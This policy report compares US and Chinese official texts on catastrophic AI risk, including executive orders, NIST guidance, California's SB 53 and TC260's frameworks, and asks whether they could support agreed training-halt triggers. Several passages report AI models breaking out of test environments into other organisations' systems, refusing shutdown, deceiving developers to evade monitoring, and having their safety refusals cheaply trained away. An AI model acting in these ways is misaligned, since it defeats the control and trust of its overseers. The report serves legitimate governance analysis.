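# Catastrophic AI Risks Named in Both US and Chinese Official Documents

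## Official risk lists and halt triggers

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments have published documents on AI risks that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of human control and military use. These risks are catastrophic, meaning they could cause mass death, damage on a national scale or a lasting loss of human control. The two countries could use the risks named by both as the basis for an agreement to stop training their most capable models once an agreed danger sign appeared. Whether these entries can support such an agreement depends on whether both governments mean the same thing by them.

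A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by having specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. The frontier moves with every new generation of models, so officials writing rules for frontier models must decide which models count. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June, uses the category "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified test. The newest Chinese risk list is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). Its preface refers to large foundation models in general and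 sets no such threshold.

In an official risk list, a government names types of harm that it wants agencies, companies or researchers to guard against. TC260's Framework 3.0 has a chapter of numbered risks, followed by chapters of technical and administrative countermeasures. American categories are spread across several texts, and some appear within legal definitions. In 2023, for instance, the White House used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broad, powerful model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Both kinds of list give regulators headings for their rules and help developers decide what to test, but they do not require anyone to stop anything.

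A halt trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges the parties to stop training certain AI models once it is met. Suppose two countries both fear AI systems that can break into computer networks without human help. They build 100 dummy networks and agree that every developer will test each new model on them at fixed points during training. If a model breaks into more than 60 without human help, its developer must report the result within a day, and developers in both countries must stop training models of that size or larger until the two governments agree on safeguards.

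AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. It published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Rival governments could hardly accept that arrangement from each other, since each would have to trust the other to judge its own models.

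Official documents are a practical place to look for shared triggers. If a government has already named a danger in its own text, negotiators don't need to persuade it that the danger exists and can start with how to measure it. There are openings for such talks. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for active study of "consensus rules" (共识性准则) on catastrophic AI risks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

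*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that TC260 wrote version 2.0 of the Chinese framework mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The committee released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and version 1.0 had already led to new domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer think this domestic audience makes the text more likely to reflect Chinese officials' real views. They also judge that version 2.0 did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. The framework is therefore better evidence of Chinese experts' concerns than of which international agreements Beijing would accept.

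### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

An executive order is a binding instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first in the series compared here, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026). A hazard can therefore be removed from US official documents in a day, even if the hazard itself has not changed.

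Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 binds federal agencies but not developers. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan has less legal weight than an order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. Agencies still have to carry out those actions, using powers they already have or later receive.

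The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the main American author of AI guidance, which organisations may follow or ignore. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than CAISI, decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order, so a Chinese delegation that wanted to discuss the American threshold would be asking about an intelligence agency's work.

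China's central body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 writes AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance and has issued a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. For version 3.0 it brought in research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). All three versions are guidance. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

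A standard is more exacting because its requirements are detailed enough for an inspector to check. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, describes one that Chinese authorities released in March 2025 and put into effect that November. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. To launch legally in China, a model must first go through a filing with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards.

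Guidance becomes a standard faster in China than in the United States. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. Both NIST's framework and TC260's are non-binding, but a Chinese developer has more reason to treat an entry as a future rule.

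The remaining group consists of diplomatic texts. China addressed its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 to other governments, and neither creates duties for Chinese companies. Such texts can still shape domestic policy. China Media Project (2024) traces the idea of an AI safety supervision system, which later Chinese policy took up, to the 2023 initiative. TC260 also presented version 1.0 of its framework as a way of implementing that initiative.

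| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | Main audience | Still current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that build or use AI | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | White House, October 2023 | Bound federal agencies | Federal agencies | No; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | White House, July 2025 | Policy agenda | Federal agencies | Yes |
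| Executive Order 14409 | White House, June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Federal agencies, frontier developers | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government, October 2023 | Diplomatic text | Other governments | Yes |
| Framework 1.0 | TC260, September 2024 | Non-binding guidance | AI developers, providers and users | Updated by 2.0 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government, July 2025 | Diplomatic text | Other governments | Yes |
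| Framework 2.0 | TC260, September 2025 | Non-binding guidance | Regulators, standards bodies, developers | Updated by 3.0 |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260, September 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Regulators, standards bodies, developers | Yes |

### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" protection against hostile people or states. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both. On the title page of Framework 3.0, TC260 translates it as "safety" in the document's title, 人工智能安全治理框架 ("AI Safety Governance Framework"), and as "security" in its own name, 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会, which it gives as a committee "on Cybersecurity".

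Translators have rendered 安全 as both "safety" and "security". TC260's own English text of version 1.0, which SESEC, a European standards office in China, reproduced in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has "safety" in its title and "safety and security risks" in a heading. The state newspaper China Daily (2024) reported the same release as a framework on "artificial intelligence security", and the law firm Haynes Boone also chose "security". The English contents page of Framework 3.0 also translates 衍生, TC260's Chinese term for one group of risks, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.

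Colville sees a problem beyond wording and concludes that the Chinese state puts political control first when it speaks of safe AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, "AI safety and security" in the official English. Scott Singer saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards. In response, Colville pointed to the March 2025 standard, to which ten of the signatories had contributed. At the top of its 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity".

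He has strong evidence of what the word can include, but it comes from rules on what chatbots may tell the public, so it is little help in judging whether Chinese experts are sincere when they write about weapons or runaway systems. Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, but they still find growing attention to catastrophic risk in the framework. Since the word 安全 in a heading isn't enough to tell which kind of risk is meant, the comparison needs to go entry by entry and look at the particular harm each government describes.

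American vocabulary has become less stable too. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI of any kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers normally use that word only for systems far beyond human ability. On the same day six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the term there refers broadly to AI. If a translator in Beijing took it literally, Chinese readers would think a document about today's products was about a technology that may not exist yet.

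### Four tests of overlap

Two governments can use the same words for a danger and still be far from a common trigger. Four questions separate the stages in between:

- Hazard: do both sides name the same type of harm?
- Sign: would both accept the same observation as evidence of it?
- Threshold: do both set the same level at which that observation calls for action?
- Response: do both expect the same thing to happen then?

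In the invented case of the dummy networks, the answers are unaided break-ins, successes on the 100 networks, more than 60 successes, and a stop to training. The order matters because people must agree on what to count before they can agree on a number. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 introduced five grades of risk in version 2.0 of the framework, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These grades could work as thresholds only if each came with a measurement that two inspectors would read the same way.

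Trump's June 2026 order and TC260's Framework 3.0 both treat AI-assisted hacking as a danger, but they look for different signs of it. The order uses a model's result on the NSA's benchmark, which measures what the model *can* do. TC260's entries on cyberattack describe things that people and systems do: attackers launch complex operations with plain-language instructions, and AI agents slip into attacking other systems while pursuing a legitimate task. A highly skilled model that had never attacked anything could therefore count as a covered frontier model under the order without matching either of TC260's descriptions. An agent of modest skill that broke out of its test environment would fit the Chinese text but might fall below the American threshold. Chinese officials could not settle such a case by running the American test themselves, because the benchmark is classified.

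## The catastrophic categories in US documents

The federal government now defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, but it started with a longer list of dangers. In October 2023 the Biden White House named three: powerful models could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable large-scale cyberattacks, and evade human control. Every main federal text since then has included cyberattacks, and most have included CBRN weapons. Evasion of human control disappeared from the list of things to test for in 2025, and part of it returned in September 2026 in a voluntary accord with six companies.

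### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a dual-use foundation model as one with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order introduced its three dangers as examples of these tasks with the words "such as", so officials could also have counted a model that was dangerous in some other way.

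A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform those tasks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, explained why in a commentary (CNAS, 2023). Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train those refusals away for a few hundred dollars. Tests of only the finished product may therefore miss what the model could do once its refusals are removed. Anyone writing a halt trigger would also have to decide whether to count what a model could do after modification, and following the 2023 definition would mean giving testers a version without the refusals.

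Biden's order also required developers of these models to report to the government. It did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training runs, how they protected the models from theft and what their safety tests had found, including any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order did not require a company to stop training, whatever its tests found.

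A year later, Biden extended the list in a national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It directed NIST's AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) to test at least two frontier models before their release. Besides cyber, biological and chemical dangers, the tests were to cover malicious behaviour that a model could carry out on its own and the ability to automate the building of other dangerous models. Such automation is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

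The definition and the reporting duty lapsed in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule making the reports quarterly but had not finished it. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on many subjects in the same document, so the revocation was not a finding that models could not evade control. Chinese officials could conclude from it only that the new administration did not want these rules.

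### NIST's lists of risks

Order 14110 had also set NIST to work on guidance, and revoking the order did not cancel what NIST had already published. In July 2024 the agency issued NIST AI 600-1, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It has twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation (confident but false answers)
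- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration (problems in how people relate to a system, such as trusting it too much)
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration (problems with parts that come from other suppliers)

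The CBRN entry is clearly catastrophic. Information security is partly catastrophic, because NIST uses the heading for both AI that makes hacking easier and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tampering with their training data. Most of the other ten can do serious harm, but usually to individuals or slowly across society. Counting the headings therefore gives a poor idea of how much NIST wrote about catastrophe.

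Loss of control is missing from NIST's list. The nearest entry is human-AI configuration, which concerns user mistakes such as accepting a system's advice without checking it. NIST explained that it had included only risks already supported by evidence and had left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). NIST could now add loss of control under its own rule, although those models did not permanently escape human control.

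NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, deals with severe harm more directly. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Trump took office. Developers following it would anticipate and plan for misuse of a model, protect the model from theft, and measure and control the risk before release. The second draft, which has not been finalized, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The document covers deliberate misuse by people, so it would not apply to a model that deceived its own developer, even though Biden's order defined "dual-use foundation model" partly by such deception.

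### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Most of the policies in Trump's AI Action Plan concern growth, such as faster permits for data centres and exports of American technology. The main passage on catastrophic risk is near the end. The White House warned there that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, naming cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It asked CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for these risks, working with developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

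CAISI was also assigned to examine AI systems from rival countries for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence, a task with no counterpart in Biden's three dangers. A separate passage on biosecurity would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This safeguard works outside the model, when a person tries to turn instructions into a pathogen.

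The plan discusses control of AI systems earlier, in its section on innovation. There the White House acknowledged that developers know how large models work in general but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

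The plan treats poor control mainly as an obstacle to using AI and as a problem for scientists to solve. It does not give CAISI's evaluators a matching instruction to test whether a model would evade its operators. This gives a negotiator less to work with than the 2023 definition did. A research programme can run for years without anyone deciding what result would be alarming enough to act on. The research could still produce the measurements needed for a trigger based on loss of control. An American official who denied that the problem existed would also have to explain why the White House wanted the Pentagon to study it.

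In the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. None of these is among the catastrophic categories compared here. Weapons and cyberattack remained after the change of government, which is some evidence that both parties accept them as real dangers.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 is entirely about cybersecurity. Most of its instructions concern defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and the Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where industry and government could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The section on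 crime covers AI agents as tools that people use unlawfully, and there is no provision for an agent that attacks a system without being told to.

The Congressional Research Service says the order continues an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, likewise places cyber risk at the centre of US policy. The narrowing is limited to this order. Elsewhere in the government, CAISI still tests models for biological and chemical dangers, and the Action Plan's instructions still stand.

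In an earlier draft of the order, officials asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, three times the period Trump accepted, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Next Web reported that the White House said in August it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The government still had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question would directly affect any joint testing with China.

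Conner also described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rejects licensing. The wording allows for both because the clause against licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not remove powers that the government holds under other laws. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the US government has already made a company stop *offering* a model because of what it could do. A halt trigger would require the government to go further and stop the training of models, under a rule that it had agreed with a rival and could not set aside when convenient.

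Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. It requires systems for national security work to be "steerable, and controllable". Control here is a purchasing criterion. An agency can meet it by choosing a different supplier, without taking a position on whether anyone should build the uncontrollable system.

### The accord of September 2026

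Alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, appeared again in a White House text on 29 September 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) agreed to four layers of checks on their frontier models. The innermost layer is a set of internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks, but not nuclear or radiological weapons. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

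That undertaking is the closest thing in recent federal texts to Biden's clause on evading human control, though it is narrower. It covers an observable behaviour, a model entering a system without authorization, but does not cover deception or resistance to correction. As Mascellino notes, it followed disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that their models had reached beyond test environments. Officials seem to have described the failure that had just occurred. Observable behaviour works better as a trigger because investigators can often establish from network records whether a model broke into something, but may have no agreed way to establish what it was trying to do.

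The other layers are an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor and a committee of the company's board. If they find a problem, the company must fix it. The accord sets no level of danger at which training must stop and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

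The accord had no dates until December. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). After meeting with this task force, the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 January 2027 they must also have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have completed a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Until the companies write the standards, outsiders can't tell what would count as failing to meet them.

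### California's law and the bills in Congress

The clearest statement of catastrophic risk in American law comes from a state. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Despite its usual name, SB 53 is a law and no longer a bill. Under it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

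- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These are close to Biden's three dangers, but the definition adds a threshold of harm. A model in training has not yet harmed anyone, so to use the definition as a trigger, officials would have to estimate how likely the model was to cause such an incident, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests to many readers. An attack that injured 51 people would meet it, while a government thinking about national survival might have in mind events thousands of times larger.

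SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't order anyone to stop training, but regulators could learn from the reports how often such incidents occur.

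Trump has tried to limit such state laws. In the December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and plaintiffs are already using SB 53 in a class action over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They cite the act to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself on the grounds that its system acted autonomously, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But a US state cannot make a treaty with China, so California's definition would matter to a halt agreement only if federal negotiators adopted it.

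Members of Congress have proposed putting similar categories into federal law, but none of the bills and drafts described below has been enacted. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced in December 2024, focused on CBRN weapons and cyberattack. It lapsed when that Congress ended. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would create a programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to test for loss of control, "scheming" by models, weaponisation by adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

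The Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows that lawmakers in both parties are concerned about loss of control, even though the Action Plan left that risk out of the evaluators' work. The bill would block a system's release but not its training. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for security testing and transparency for frontier models. In September 2026, Duball described Congress as at an impasse on AI legislation, with Trump still opposed to it. A Chinese delegation would have good reason to treat these texts as evidence of what some American lawmakers fear rather than as commitments.

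### Categories by document

The table shows which catastrophic categories each document names as a danger or assigns for testing. "Partly" means that the document's wording covers only part of the category.

| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024, voluntary) | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No; covers deliberate misuse |
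| AI Action Plan (2025) | Yes, plus explosives | Yes | No; control is a research aim |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No | Yes | No |
| White House Accord (2026, voluntary) | Partly: biological and chemical | Yes | Partly: alignment and unintended access to systems |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Yes | Yes, without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025, a bill) | Partly: weaponisation in general | Partly: threats to critical infrastructure | Yes |

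## The catastrophic categories in Chinese documents

In China, unlike in the United States, most of the catastrophic categories appear in one document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, and the committee has given them more prominence over time. In 2024, cyberattack, weapons and loss of control accounted for three of the framework's 26 numbered risks. By 2026, its preface discussed automated cyberattack and the possible loss of human control, and preventing loss of control had become one of its five governing principles. Most of the listed risks are still more ordinary faults and harms, such as false answers and badly labelled training data.

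### How TC260 sorts the risks

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, such as made-up facts in a model's output or training data that an attacker has altered. Application risks arise when people use a system badly or maliciously, or when the system does damage as it works. Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics as AI spreads. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, pay its bills. The agent might generate a fake invoice (inherent), a thief might hijack the agent's login (application), and the company's clerks might lose their jobs (secondary).

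A single catastrophe can fall into several of TC260's risk classes. In version 3.0, TC260 lists models that bypass their safeguards among the inherent risks, and agents that attack computer systems on their own among the application risks. It lists AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk, introduced with the words "may even" (甚至可能). One incident could start with a model bypassing its safeguards and end with people unable to stop it. TC260 sets out separate countermeasures for each class, so a developer worried about runaway systems has to consult all three sets.

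### Version 1.0: three entries out of 26

Version 1.0 had only two categories, inherent risks and application risks, with 13 entries in each. All the catastrophic entries were application risks, which TC260 divided into four groups: cyberspace, the real world, cognition (what people believe) and ethics. Cyberattack came fourth in the cyberspace group, after harmful content, unlabelled AI output and office staff leaking secrets to chatbots. Weapons came last in the real-world group, in an entry that also covered cyber weapons. Loss of control was the last entry in the whole list, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order.

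These three entries total four sentences in the official English text that SESEC reproduced. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, nevertheless credited TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in *AI Safety in China #17*. That seems generous, although the entry on control was the first explicit scenario of future loss of control in a Chinese AI safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

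Version 1.0 also lists a supply chain security risk that concerns American policy, although TC260 does not name the United States. The committee warned that "certain countries" might use export restrictions and other coercive measures to cut off chips, software and tools, and it kept this entry in version 3.0. American negotiators who wanted to use the framework as common ground would find what looks like their own chip policy listed as an AI safety risk.

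### Version 2.0: more detail on extreme risks

TC260 issued version 2.0 in September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre. The committee added the class of secondary risks and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in this version, only slightly more than before, but they found that it discusses the catastrophic ones in more depth. On weapons, TC260 was now concerned that terrorists might extract dangerous knowledge that models absorb in training. The Straits Times reports that the committee also added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence to its earlier loss-of-control scenario. Version 2.0 also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

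It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would let people stop a running system, whereas a halt trigger would stop developers from training the next one. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer of version 2.0, counted the discussion of extreme risks among its most important updates because he thought it brought existential risks into policy.

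Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. TC260 feared that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" from them. It proposed strengthening assessments of how flaws spread from such models, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 explained that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Biden's 2023 definition reflected a similar worry. A halt agreement would not solve this problem, because it would not recall models that people had already downloaded.

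### Version 3.0: from future scenario to reported incidents

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". It warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world. It also says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (translated by Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

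Recursive self-improvement has now appeared in official documents from both countries, since Biden's 2024 memorandum covered a form of it. TC260 goes further by treating self-acceleration as already visible, but in its preface it calls only for "attention and vigilance". It doesn't specify how to measure how far the trend has gone.

The list of inherent risks grew to 17. One entry covers models that depart from expected behaviour, and TC260 added a boxed note on reported cases, including models that refused to shut down or broke out of test environments into real systems. In version 1.0, the corresponding risk was that AI might become uncontrollable "in the future". Now that there are reported cases, Chinese and American officials could start by comparing evidence instead of arguing over whether such behaviour is possible.

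TC260 also changed the order of the application risks. The 2024 list began with harmful content. Version 3.0 begins with agents, followed by robots and other AI with a physical body, and then cyberattack, which now has its own group. The order is not an official ranking, but it fits Wen Yuheng's statement to China Daily that TC260 paid closer attention to agents because their actions in virtual space now have tangible effects in the real world.

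An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, more than the other two appendices combined. Only part of the text's coverage of agents concerns catastrophe. The four entries on agents in the main list deal with stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. In most such failures, a company would lose money or data. But they could lead to something worse, because an agent with excessive permissions has fewer restrictions to get around if it starts to misbehave.

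The opening principles also changed. In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 text adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The same chapter contains the call for consensus rules on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) but does not define the term. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses the Chinese framework, sets the threshold at deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. That is far above the threshold in California's law, so the US and Chinese governments could agree to prevent "catastrophe" but mean different things by it.

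The principle on preventing loss of control has a political source. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this passage. It is a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development. Two months after the speech, TC260 listed the same four items in the same order, followed by the same aims of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Chinese officials who might ignore a technical committee have good reason to take the president's words seriously, though those words are general enough to fit almost any policy.

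### The texts around the framework

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative 12 days before Biden signed his order. The Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control and urges countries to prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, but it does not name weapons of mass destruction. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 deals more with methods, such as testing, grading risks and sharing information about threats. Both texts are evidence that Beijing will discuss these subjects abroad, but neither is precise enough for an inspector to know what to look for.

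Chinese law is not much more specific. Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new legal requirements. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that the clause does give later rules a basis in statute. China's legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft of a comprehensive law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into such legislation.

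TC260 has done more in standards and technical guidance. Its guideline on responding to AI emergencies set procedures and assigned institutional roles, though it mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI. An emergency procedure matters for a halt because someone has to receive the warning and have the authority to act on it. That official would still need to know which test results counted as an emergency.

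The committee has also formed an AI safety working group, WG9. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* treats the group's expected update of the AI safety standards system as a key sign of what will come next. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 security threats and countermeasures for each. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes most of these threats as near-term problems, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260's report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

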